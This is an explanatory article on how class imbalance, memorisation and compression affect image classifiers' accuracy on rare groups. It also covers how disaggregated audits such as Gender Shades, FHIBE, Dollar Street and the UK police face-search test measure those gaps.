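If a dataset is imbalanced enough, a network can lose the ability to tell the rare categories apart. Fang and colleagues predicted this effect and called it minority collapse. They considered a dataset with several large categories of equal size and several small ones of equal size, and defined the imbalance ratio as the size of a large category divided by the size of a small one. To simplify the mathematics, they modelled only the last layer of the network. They let each picture's features take any values, as long as the features and the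 category vectors stayed within a limit on their average squared length. This limit plays the role of weight decay.

The last layer holds one vector for each category. The network multiplies a picture's features by each vector to get a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. With ten categories of equal size, the best solution spreads the vectors as widely as possible, with about 96 degrees between any two. As the imbalance ratio rises, the vectors of the small categories move closer together, and above a certain threshold they become identical. Any given picture then gets the same score for every small category, so the network cannot distinguish between them, even on pictures it was trained on.

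This happens because long, well-separated vectors reduce the penalty for mistakes but use up the limited length. Separating two small categories prevents so many fewer mistakes than separating two large ones that, above the threshold, the network does better on average by using all the available length for the large categories.

Fang and colleagues proved that the vectors become identical as the imbalance ratio goes to infinity. Their evidence for a finite threshold came from numerical solutions and experiments on real networks trained on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. Some networks collapsed only in extreme conditions. With seven large categories, ResNet18 collapsed on CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 5,000 to 1, which left one training picture in each small category.

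Accuracy can fall before the collapse is complete. Fang and colleagues kept the small categories at five or six pictures each and made the large categories 1,000 times as big. Accuracy on the small categories fell. In one FashionMNIST test it was 5.5%, worse than random guessing among ten categories, because the network assigned many of the pictures to large categories. Accuracy therefore depends on a category's share of the data as well as its number of examples.

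Hong and Ling worked out that, in the simplified model, the small categories collapse if each has fewer than (*N*λ)² pictures, where *N* is the size of the whole training set and λ is the strength of the penalty on large features and vectors. With five categories of 500 pictures and five of 100, *N* is 3,000, so the critical value of λ is √100 / 3,000, or about 0.0033. When Hong and Ling trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with these category sizes, the small categories collapsed at that value. In another test, they set λ to 0.005 and gradually enlarged the large categories. The small ones, with 100 pictures each, collapsed when the large ones reached about 300 each.

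This result doesn't extend to every dataset with a 3-to-1 imbalance, because the penalty was about 160 times as strong as in some of Hong and Ling's other experiments. In *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024) derived a similar threshold that applies to each category separately, *N*²λ² × *K* / (*K* − 1) for *K* categories. For one of the sets with the weaker penalty, with 30,000 pictures in ten categories, the formula gives a threshold of one picture, far below the 1,000 pictures in each of the smallest categories.

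The threshold grows with the square of the dataset's size. If engineers collect ten times as many pictures in the same proportions and keep the same penalty, each category becomes ten times as large, but the threshold becomes a hundred times as high. Hong and Ling proved that if the penalty shrinks in proportion as the dataset grows, the effect of a fixed imbalance gradually disappears. They warn that the theory only partly explains real networks. It correctly predicted when the small categories would merge, but real networks lost the distinctions among all ten categories under a weaker penalty than it predicted.

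Rare categories are at a disadvantage even below the threshold. Dang and colleagues found that the vectors of common categories are longer and further apart, which leaves less of the feature space for rare ones.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, tested whether averaging the penalty over all pictures causes this distortion. They trained ResNet18 on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest category was 100 times the size of the smallest. One run used the ordinary average. The other averaged the penalty within each category and then across categories, so every category had the same weight.

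They compared the directions of the categories by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and about −0.11 for ten evenly spread ones. With the ordinary average, the cosines ranged from about −0.3 between the largest categories to about 0.1 between the smallest. With the category averages, they were all close to −0.11. This is good evidence that the ordinary average causes the distortion, though an even arrangement of categories doesn't guarantee that a network will recognise new pictures. Even at a ratio of 100 to 1, these networks, which had no weight decay, were far from a complete collapse, which would have given a cosine of 1.

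Minority collapse can also affect networks that produce embeddings. Contrastive learning trains such a network to place pictures of the same category close together and others far apart. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues, 2026) considers one large category and several small ones of equal size. It proves that under InfoNCE, a common contrastive penalty, the small categories collapse to a single point if the large one makes up about 93% of the data or more. The bound is conservative, so the collapse may begin at a lower share. Like the other proofs, this one assumes that the network can place any picture anywhere.

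All these results are about the categories that a network is trained to separate. In a dataset labelled by facial expression, minority collapse could merge two rare expressions, but it wouldn't explain why a network recognises the same expression less well in one ethnic group than in another.

### Memorising rare cases

Large networks often fit rare examples instead of averaging them away. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, points out that deep networks typically label 95–100% of their training images correctly, even when their accuracy on new images is only 50–80%. They can even learn randomly assigned labels, and on ImageNet they reproduced more than 90% of them.

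Feldman defines memorisation by comparing models trained with and without one example. If models trained with a picture label it correctly 95% of the time, and models trained without it do so 20% of the time, its memorisation score is the difference, 0.75. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised if the score exceeds a fixed value, such as 0.5.

Feldman argues that memorising single pictures is often necessary, even though it looks wasteful. Most categories contain many subgroups. Pictures of birds, for example, vary by species, viewpoint and setting. In a dataset of *n* pictures, many subgroups appear only once. Memorising that one example helps with others like it if the subgroup makes up about 1/*n* of all pictures in the world, but is useless if the subgroup is far rarer. A single example doesn't show which kind of subgroup it comes from, so a learning program must memorise both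 kinds to get the useful ones.

Feldman considers a training set of 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subgroups, whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subgroup. With ten equally common labels, the lowest achievable error is about 15%, and a classifier that doesn't fit these single examples has an error about seven percentage points higher.

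In the number-line example, a network that had memorised one member of A at 10 could recognise a new one at 9.8, regardless of A's mean. This works only if learning the label of one picture also changes the network's answers for similar pictures. Feldman shows that some simpler classifiers behave this way and argues that deep networks probably do too.

A follow-up, *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), estimated how much individual training pictures affect a network's answers on test pictures. Some of the memorised pictures were mislabelled or were outliers, but others clearly improved accuracy on similar test pictures. This supports Feldman's explanation and means that limiting memorisation will reduce accuracy most for under-represented subgroups.

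One such limit is differential privacy, a training method that restricts how much any single example can change the model. Feldman cites results on two sets of digit images. With differential privacy, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98% on the easier set and from 92.8% to 82.7% on the harder one.

### When a network averages and when it memorises

Minority collapse and memorisation can't both describe the same category, because a network that has memorised the rare training pictures gets them right, while one that has collapsed gets many of them wrong. Fang and colleagues note that total training error can remain very small after a collapse, because the rare categories contribute so little to it. A developer therefore has to check training accuracy for each category separately.

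Strong weight decay and extreme imbalance make collapse more likely. Memorisation is more likely in a large network with weak penalties, and it helps most when the labels are reliable. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* warns that memorising can reduce accuracy if many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

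*Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that when a category has fewer training pictures than a certain threshold, error on new pictures is lowest if the features of its examples keep some of their spread. A network can therefore fit every rare training picture and still lose accuracy because it has mapped them all to the same point. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a network with new combinations. For instance, a network that had memorised a rare type of chair and a rare type of room might recognise that chair in that room.

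If training accuracy on a rare category is low, a developer should look first at weight decay and the category's weight in the average. If training accuracy is high but accuracy on new pictures is poor, the network has probably fitted examples that don't cover the category well, and more varied pictures are likely to help more than extra weight on the old ones. If the errors occur mainly on unusual backgrounds, the cause is probably a shortcut, and pasting the same objects onto their usual backgrounds should remove most of the errors.

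### What compression removes

Companies often compress a trained network so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. Pruning sets some of its internal numbers to zero, and quantisation stores them with less precision. Feldman's account implies that compression should reduce accuracy most on rare cases, because it leaves less room for memorised exceptions.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, tested compression on several datasets, including ImageNet. They trained 30 networks for each setting and counted the categories whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy did.

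| Compression | Overall accuracy on ImageNet | Categories significantly affected, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 |
| 8-bit fixed-point quantisation | 76.46% | 119 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 |

Removing half of the network's weights lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point but significantly affected 170 categories. Some of these did better relative to the average, but the losses were larger than the gains. The smallest counts in the table mean little, because Hooker and colleagues used a 5% significance level, at which about 50 of 1,000 categories would appear significantly affected by chance.

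Hooker and colleagues concluded that quantisation does less uneven damage than pruning, but their results don't support a general preference for quantisation. It did less uneven damage than 90% pruning, which also lowered overall accuracy by four points. However, fixed-point quantisation affected more categories than 30% pruning, even though overall accuracy was the same.

They also identified pictures for which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned ones. At 90% pruning, these made up about 10% of the ImageNet test set. Even the unpruned networks classified only 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of the whole test set.

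Not all of the pictures affected by compression were rare cases. In a study, 85 participants judged that 20% of the affected pictures had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. The affected pictures were also more likely to show several objects, or an object that is easy to confuse with another category. Some of the predictions that compression changes are therefore for pictures with no clear correct label.

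CelebA provides more direct evidence about people. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* found that compression was more likely to change a model's labels for pictures with attributes that were rare in the training set. These experiments used networks that are small by today's standards, so the numbers may not apply to current models. But a compressed network can have nearly the same overall accuracy as the original and still be less accurate for a rare group, so developers need to retest it on each group.

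## Testing a classifier group by group

A disaggregated test measures a classifier's error rate separately for each group in the pictures. It can reveal failures that overall accuracy hides. For example, a classifier could score 96% overall but mislabel two in five pictures from a small group.

The test pictures must be new to the classifier. A large network can memorise its training pictures, so a test that reuses them will overstate its accuracy on new ones. Overlap is hard to rule out when a vendor keeps its training data secret, since any picture from the web might be in it. It is safer to take new photographs and keep them private until the test is over.

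### Choosing the error measure

Suppose a tester runs a gender classifier on 100 women and 300 men. It labels 20 of the women as men and 15 of the men as women, so it is wrong about 20% of the women and 5% of the men.

The tester could instead ask how often each label is wrong. Of the 95 people labelled "woman", 16% are men, and of the 305 labelled "man", 7% are women. But these figures depend on how many women and men are in the test. With 300 women and the same error rates, 6% of the people labelled "woman" would be men and 17% of those labelled "man" would be women, so the "man" label would now be wrong more often. The share of each group that the classifier gets wrong is the better measure for comparing groups, because it stays at 20% for women and 5% for men in both tests.

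Some systems return no answer when they fail to find a face. If a system finds no face for 10 people out of 100 and mislabels 9 of the other 90, its error rate is 10% without the missing cases and 19% with them. If the system misses one group's faces more often, leaving these cases out will make the gap between groups look smaller than it is.

### Why 20 people are not enough

In a group of 20, each person counts for five percentage points, so a five-point gap between two such groups is a difference of one person.

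When test groups are small, chance alone often produces a gap of five percentage points or more between their error rates. If a classifier mislabels 10% of people in both groups, a test with 20 people from each will show a gap that large about 79% of the time. A small test can also miss a real problem. A classifier with a true error rate of 5% has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of labeling all 20 people correctly.

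For two groups of *n* people with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the 95% margin of error for the gap is roughly 1.96 × √((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*). With error rates of 5% and 10%, it shrinks slowly:

| People in each group | Margin of error for the gap |
|---|---|
| 20 | 16 points |
| 100 | 7 points |
| 211 | 5 points |
| 435 | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 2 points |

With 211 people in each group, the test would still miss a true five-point gap about half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below five points as above. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 435 people per group. Large gaps can be detected with far fewer people, about 30 per group for error rates of 5% and 35%.

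Adding pictures of the same people improves a test less than adding pictures of new people, because a system that has trouble with someone's face will probably get many of that person's pictures wrong. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested commercial systems on 80 celebrities, 20 in each of four groups, with 20 pictures of each person. The usual correction divides the number of pictures by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of pictures per person and ρ is the correlation between results for the same person. If ρ is 0.5, the 400 pictures in each group are equivalent to only about 38 independent ones.

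Dividing people into many groups also makes it easier to mistake chance differences for real ones. Fifty groups allow 1,225 pairwise comparisons, and at the 5% significance level about 61 of these would look significant by chance alone. Testers should therefore decide which comparisons matter before they see the results, and check any surprising gap on images of new people.

### Recording the light and the camera

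Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) point out in *Gender Shades* that default camera settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin. A gap between groups may therefore come partly from the photographs.

Suppose a classifier mislabels 2% of well-lit pictures and 12% of poorly lit ones, regardless of who is in them. If 80% of one group's pictures and 40% of another's are well lit, the groups' error rates are 4% and 8%. A tester who recorded the lighting can compare the groups separately in good and poor light, and will find no gap in either. The second group would still have twice the error rate in everyday use if its everyday pictures are just as dark. Better exposure or more dark pictures in the training set would help, but adding well-lit pictures of the second group would do little.

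### Gender Shades

The best-known group-by-group test is *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, published in 2018. They first checked two existing sets of test faces. About 80% of the people in IJB-A, a US government set, had lighter skin, as did 86% of those in Adience, a set for testing gender and age classifiers. High accuracy on these sets was therefore weak evidence of accuracy for people with darker skin.

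Buolamwini and Gebru built their own test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because these countries had many women in parliament and populations near opposite ends of the range of skin colours. Three annotators labelled each portrait, and a dermatologist decided the final skin type. The gender labels were based on names, titles and appearance rather than self-report. Buolamwini and Gebru then merged the six Fitzpatrick skin types into "lighter" and "darker", partly because a label from a photograph could easily be off by one type.

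Each of the four combinations of gender and skin type had about 270 to 385 people. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. They included Face++ because earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Asia and the West each tended to do better on their own populations.

| System | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
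|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

These figures are the percentage of each group that the systems mislabelled. The margin of error for IBM's 34.7% is less than six percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap. Darker-skinned women were 21% of the people in the test but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors, depending on the system.

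The Face++ results show why a test needs to cover combinations of skin type and gender. Face++ was wrong about 16.5% of darker-skinned people and 4.7% of lighter-skinned people, but almost all its errors on darker skin were on women. It did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on any other group, which can't be seen from the error rates by skin type alone.

Two row labels in the full published table appear to be swapped. The row marked "PPV" gives the share of each group that the system classified correctly, and the row marked "TPR" gives the share of each predicted label that was correct. The error rates above are correct.

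The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones and varied less in pose. To check whether this caused the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately, because its portraits were consistent in quality and included people of all skin types. Microsoft's system mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else, which is good evidence that differences between countries were not the main cause. The result is weaker evidence that the system was perfect on lighter-skinned women, because there were only about 27 of them, and a system with a true error rate of 10% would get all 27 right about 6% of the time.

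### What the vendors changed

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three vendors had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst groups fell from 20.8 points to 1.5 for Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++. IBM's gap only halved, from 34.4 points to 16.7.

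The vendors had not received the test portraits, so they could not have trained on them, but they knew which task and groups the auditors would examine. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's system mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's mislabelled 22.5%. These rates are close to those of the first three vendors before the audit, which suggests that publicity prompted the improvements. The follow-up audit excluded faces that a system failed to detect, so its error rates may be slightly too low.

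By October 2019, Amazon had also improved. When Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested gender classification on their celebrity pictures, the largest gap between groups was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon. For Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered, it was 19 points.

The systems also estimated age in the same test, and an answer counted as correct if it was within eight years. Microsoft and Amazon both did worst on darker-skinned women, each with a gap of about 29 points. The size of this gap is very uncertain because each group had only 20 people. If the correlation between pictures of the same person is 0.5, the margin of error for Microsoft is about 20 points. A gap is still likely, which supports Raji and colleagues' suggestion that companies may fix only the tasks that auditors publicly test.

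They also warn that equal accuracy across groups can make a harmful task look acceptable. A gender classifier with only two labels has no correct label for many non-binary people, however small the accuracy gaps between groups are.

### What Gender Shades could show about training data

*Gender Shades* showed that three products made far more errors on one group. People often cite it as proof that unbalanced training data causes biased classifiers, but it could not establish the cause because none of the vendors had disclosed their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru could count faces only in public test sets.

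They cautioned that darker skin alone might not be the cause, because it could go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) then tested how much various features influence a classifier's answer. When faces were cropped to leave out the hair, overall accuracy was still high and the gap between groups remained. The study concluded that hair length was not the cause and pointed to differences in the lips, eyes and cheeks. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) reports that Muthukumar concluded skin type itself has a minimal effect on these classifiers' decisions.

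Scarcity could still be the underlying cause. If a training set has few women with a particular face shape, a classifier can learn to treat that shape as a sign of a man and then mislabel many women who have it. Adding more varied faces would also explain the vendors' quick improvement, but they may have changed other things in the new versions. To show that the data caused the gap, someone would have to train the same network on two datasets that differ only in their mix of people and compare the results.

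### FHIBE

In November 2025, the research company Sony AI published a more detailed set of test images, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), in *Nature*. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or regions, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Everyone pictured in Sony's dataset signed a consent form and received at least the local minimum wage for their time. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) explain in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that participants can withdraw later. Sony then releases a new version without their pictures and tells users to delete the old one. The terms forbid training on the images, except to develop methods for detecting or reducing bias. If developers comply, FHIBE will remain independent of the systems it tests.

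Participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, so the labels don't depend on someone else's guess. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), the project's leader says the team asked for pronouns because people disclose them more readily than sex or gender identity. Participants also described their hairstyle, the lighting and the weather. The image files record the camera model and settings such as shutter speed.

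The sample excludes children, people who failed a short English test, and residents of mainland China and four US states, including California. Sony planned for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but ended up with too few older people and too many people of African and Asian ancestry.

Dividing FHIBE's 1,981 people into 50 groups leaves about 40 in each. If a classifier's error rates on two such groups are 5% and 10%, the margin of error for that 5-point gap is more than 11 points. Tests on FHIBE can therefore detect small gaps between broad categories, but only large ones between its narrowest groups. Adding more people would be expensive. Sony spent about $308,500 collecting the images, or $156 per person, not counting quality checks, legal work and staff. At that price, 435 people in each of 50 groups would cost about $3.4 million.

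Sony's team has used FHIBE for nine tasks. Some involve locating faces, whole bodies, or points like the hips and feet in a picture. Others involve outlining parts of the body, restoring or sharpening a face, or answering questions about a picture. Face verification checks whether two pictures show the same person, which is a different task from searching a police database.

*FHIBE*, the team's own summary, reports that models tended to do better on younger people and people with lighter skin, though the results varied by model and task. Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing* lists the lower performance on older people among the previously undocumented biases.

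Some models were also less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns. Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI* (2025) reports that tests with FHIBE linked this to the greater variety of hairstyles in this group, a factor that had been overlooked. The team's summary adds that CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, misgendered people because of their hairstyle and presentation. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* found a gap even with the hair cropped out, so hairstyle may matter for some models and not for others. If most of a model's errors are on women with short hair, a developer can add pictures of them, since more pictures of women with long hair will do little. A tester could confirm the cause by changing only the hair in a picture and checking whether the label changes.

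Some models that answer questions about pictures responded to neutral questions about people's occupations by describing them as sex workers, drug dealers or thieves, and did so more often for certain pronoun and ancestry groups. BLIP-2, one of them, associated people of African ancestry with rural settings more than it did other people. When asked what crime a person had committed, models sometimes gave toxic answers, more often for people with African or Asian ancestry, darker skin or "he/him" pronouns. That question presumes guilt, so the results don't show how often models accuse people unprompted.

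CLIP and BLIP-2 are much older than the strongest models of 2026. The results are good evidence that such gaps exist and that FHIBE can reveal them, but they don't give error rates for current products.

### Household objects from poorer homes

Object recognition needs the same kind of test. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six systems on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries. The collection also records each family's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. Five of the systems came from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and the sixth was trained only on public data. Each system gave its five best guesses for a photograph, and human annotators decided whether any of them matched the object.

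Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for homes with incomes above $3,500. It was about 15 points lower for pictures from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for pictures from the United States. All six systems were less accurate for poorer homes. Each income band had about 2,400 pictures, but many came from the same home, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent pictures would.

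One picture shows soap in a home in Nepal with an income of $288 a month. All six systems labeled it as food, such as cheese, bread or spam. Their guesses for a soap dispenser in a British home were mostly related to bathrooms. DeVries and colleagues think such pictures are hard because the objects look different from the majority and appear in different places, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom. In those places, the shortcut of identifying an object by its surroundings fails.

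DeVries and colleagues also looked at where the pictures in three common training sets came from. Far fewer came from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia than the populations of those places would suggest. Dataset builders had usually searched the web for English words, which misses pictures with captions in other languages. A search for "wedding" in Hindi, for example, returns different-looking pictures from a search in English. These are plausible causes, but the researchers didn't test them by retraining a system on a more even dataset.

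Some of the gap may come from the labels. Dollar Street names certain objects by their use, so a "refrigerator" in a poorer home may be a set of pots for keeping things cool. A system that answers "pot" is then marked wrong even though it described the picture correctly. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) gives each Dollar Street picture two labels, one for the object and one for its function. A straw mat originally labeled "bed" is now labeled both "straw mat" and "object used for sleeping". A tester can then accept either answer, or score them separately.

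To find out what makes a picture hard to classify, *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) had annotators compare about 14,000 Dollar Street images with three typical pictures of the same object. The annotators recorded differences in features such as pose, size and style, and whether something hid part of the object. Like the hairstyle records in FHIBE, these labels can help a developer trace a gap between countries to a more specific problem that can be fixed.

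DeVries and colleagues tested the versions available in February 2019. Current models recognise everyday objects far better overall, but the gap between rich and poor homes may not have closed, because overall accuracy can rise while a gap stays the same. A developer can't rely on the 2019 figures to describe a current model and would have to run the test again. New photographs would be preferable because Dollar Street has been public for years and may be in the training data.

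### Whether more data closes the gaps

In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested whether these problems disappear as datasets grow, using 14 versions of CLIP. Some were trained on LAION-400M and others on LAION-2B, which has about 2 billion images with English captions.

The test used portraits of 597 people from the Chicago Face Dataset, all with a neutral expression and the same grey T-shirt. The people had chosen their own race and gender labels from a short list. For each portrait, the model had to choose from eight descriptions: human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal and suspicious person.

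CLIP converts the picture and each description into embeddings, then computes the cosine between the picture's embedding and each description's. It multiplies each cosine by 100 and converts the results into probabilities that add up to 100%. Even a 0.01 lead in cosine makes one description 2.7 times as probable as another, and a 0.03 lead makes it 20 times as probable.

The table gives the percentage of men in each group whom each of three models labelled "criminal", first with the smaller training set and then with the larger one. ViT-L-14 has almost three times as many parameters as the other two.

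| Model | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 89 → 49 | 84 → 38 | 63 → 27 | 42 → 10 |
| ViT-B-32 | 99 → 80 | 98 → 51 | 89 → 33 | 89 → 10 |
| ViT-L-14 | 12 → 77 | 2 → 71 | 8 → 61 | 0 → 29 |

With more data, the two smaller models used the label less often for every group of men, while the large model used it much more often, with increases of 65 percentage points for Black men and 69 for Latino men. Chance in the choice of portraits can't explain changes this large.

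When trained on the extra data, the large model mostly replaced one insulting label for Black men with another. The share labelled "criminal" rose by about as much as the share labelled "suspicious person" fell, while the share labelled "human being" hardly changed. That share changed much more for other groups, rising by 50 percentage points for Asian men and falling by 56 for White women.

The datasets also differed in how they were filtered. LAION's builders kept an image and its caption only if an existing CLIP model scored them as similar enough, and they lowered the minimum score from 0.30 for LAION-400M to 0.28 for the later collection. The larger set may therefore have had worse captions. The comparison also included only one large model design, so the results don't establish that large models in general get worse with more data. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that different labels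 or wording could reverse the findings.

The study rules out the claim that more data reliably removes bias. Five times as many pictures from the same source give a model more examples of rare faces, which can reduce errors caused by seeing too few. But they don't change a group's share of the data, and they repeat any link in the captions between a group and crime. A larger model may learn such links more thoroughly, though Birhane and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

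Overall accuracy does not show whether a model has become more biased against particular groups. In an earlier experiment, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) found that increasing the training data from 400 million to 2.3 billion image-text pairs raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5%. It also doubled the model's measured association of Black women with "criminal" and quintupled it for Black men.

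Checking only for notorious errors can also miss other common ones. In 2015, Google's photo app labelled pictures of Jacky Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Birhane and colleagues report that such labels became rarer with more data, but they were already close to zero with the smaller dataset, and the largest drop for any group was under two percentage points. Models from *DataComp* (2023), a project that compares ways to select training data from the web, gave human faces a non-human label at most 0.1% of the time. Yet the project's models labelled 20.7% of Black men, 19.3% of East Asian men and 17% of Southeast Asian men as women.

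## Testing face search, with the British police database as the case

A face search compares one photograph with every face in a database, whereas a gender classifier only chooses between two labels. The most serious mistake a face search can make is to return an innocent stranger. British police run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an official test. They compare a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera, with the Police National Database's roughly 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they detain.

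### From a photograph to a list of candidates

The software finds the face in the picture and converts it into an embedding. It compares this with the stored embedding of every face in the database and gives each pair a similarity score, such as the cosine between the two embeddings. It drops every face that scores below a set threshold and returns the rest as a candidate list, highest score first. A trained operator then compares the candidates with the original picture by eye and passes any apparent match to an investigator. The Home Office treats a match as a lead, and investigators must look for other evidence before they act on it.

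Engineers usually train the network on photographs of many people, treating each person as a category whose pictures should lie close together. If most of the people are White, most of the training loss comes from White faces, and the network learns the features that distinguish them. These might include hair and eye colour, which do little to separate people who nearly all have black hair and brown eyes. The network can then place photographs of different people from a rare group too close together.

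Suppose all members of a group share a component that makes up 80% of the squared length of their embeddings, and the rest is unrelated from one person to the next. The cosine between two different members is then about 0.8. If the shared component is only 30%, the cosine is about 0.3. With a threshold of 0.7, the system would match almost any two people in the first group and almost no two in the second. If two pictures of the same person score 0.9 in both groups, the right person still comes first in the list whenever they are in the database, so a test that checks only whether the right person comes first would not reveal these false matches.

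### Two error rates and one threshold

Testers therefore run two kinds of search, one for people who are in the database and one for people who are not. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of the first kind that return the right person. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of the second kind that wrongly return a match.

Raising the threshold removes weak matches, both right and wrong, so it lowers both rates. Without a threshold, the software always returns the most similar faces it has, so the FPIR is 100%.

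### The National Physical Laboratory's test

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the software behind the national database, an algorithm from the company Cognitec. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the government published that December, describes a test with 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76. They came from acting agencies and the police cadets, and they stated their own ethnicity and gender. They included 60 Black women, 51 Black men, 98 Asian people and 168 White people.

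The test database held about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photographs, with about 30,000 from each of six groups: Asian, Black and White women and men. The testers searched it with volunteers' custody-style portraits, phone and camera pictures, and selfies. They ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's reference photograph in the database and 3,914 without it.

With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so misses were rare in every group. The differences between groups appeared in the searches for people who were not in the database. The table gives the laboratory's rates as results per 1,000 searches.

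| Result per 1,000 searches | Threshold 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right person returned, everyone | 919 | 974 | 990 | 995 | 998 |
| False match, everyone | 0 | 2 | 27 | 131 | 326 |
| False match, White | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 24 | 116 |
| False match, Asian | 0 | 2 | 40 | 186 | 437 |
| False match, Black | 0 | 6 | 55 | 237 | 510 |
| False match, Black men | 0 | 0 | 4 | 62 | 268 |
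| False match, Black women | 0 | 12 | 99 | 385 | 716 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29, at 5.2%, than for those over 41, at 0.1%.

Chance can't explain the gap between White people and the other two groups, but the gap's exact size is uncertain. The standard error for Black women is 2.6 percentage points, so their true rate could be from about 50 to 150 false matches per 1,000 searches. For White people, the standard error is as large as the rate, as it would be if there had been only one false match. Ratios such as "100 times as many" are therefore unreliable, and they also depend on the threshold. When the threshold dropped from 0.80 to 0.70, the ratio of Black women's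 false match rate to White women's fell from roughly 100 to five, but the difference grew from 98 to 567 false matches per 1,000 searches.

A threshold of 0.90 removed every false match but caused more missed matches. The search then found 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of White people and 86.9% of Black people, with Black men lowest at 83.0%. The laboratory considers that a missed match has little effect on the person in the picture, because police carry on as if they had no photograph. It can still matter to a victim whose attacker stays unidentified.

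### What the rates mean for a police search

The Home Office and police chiefs have refused to say which threshold the police use, but the Home Office *Summary* gives a TPIR of over 99% at the police's setting. Based on the laboratory's results, that suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

The share of matches that are wrong depends on how often the person police are looking for is in the database, as well as on the FPIR. If police ran 1,000 searches for Black women at a threshold of 0.80, and 100 of the women were in the database, the system would find about 99 of them and return false matches for about 89 of the other 900, so nearly half the matches would be wrong. If 500 of the women were in the database, only 9% would be wrong. For White people, 1,000 searches with 100 in the database would return about 99 correct matches and fewer than one false match.

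The size of the database also affects the FPIR, because every extra face is another chance of a false match. If all comparisons had the same independent chance of producing a false match, an FPIR of 2.7% with 180,000 images would become 24% with 1.8 million. The national database is about ten times larger than that. Real comparisons are not independent, and the national database doesn't hold equal numbers from each group, so nobody can convert the laboratory's rates directly into national ones. But at the same threshold and image quality, the national rates are almost certainly higher.

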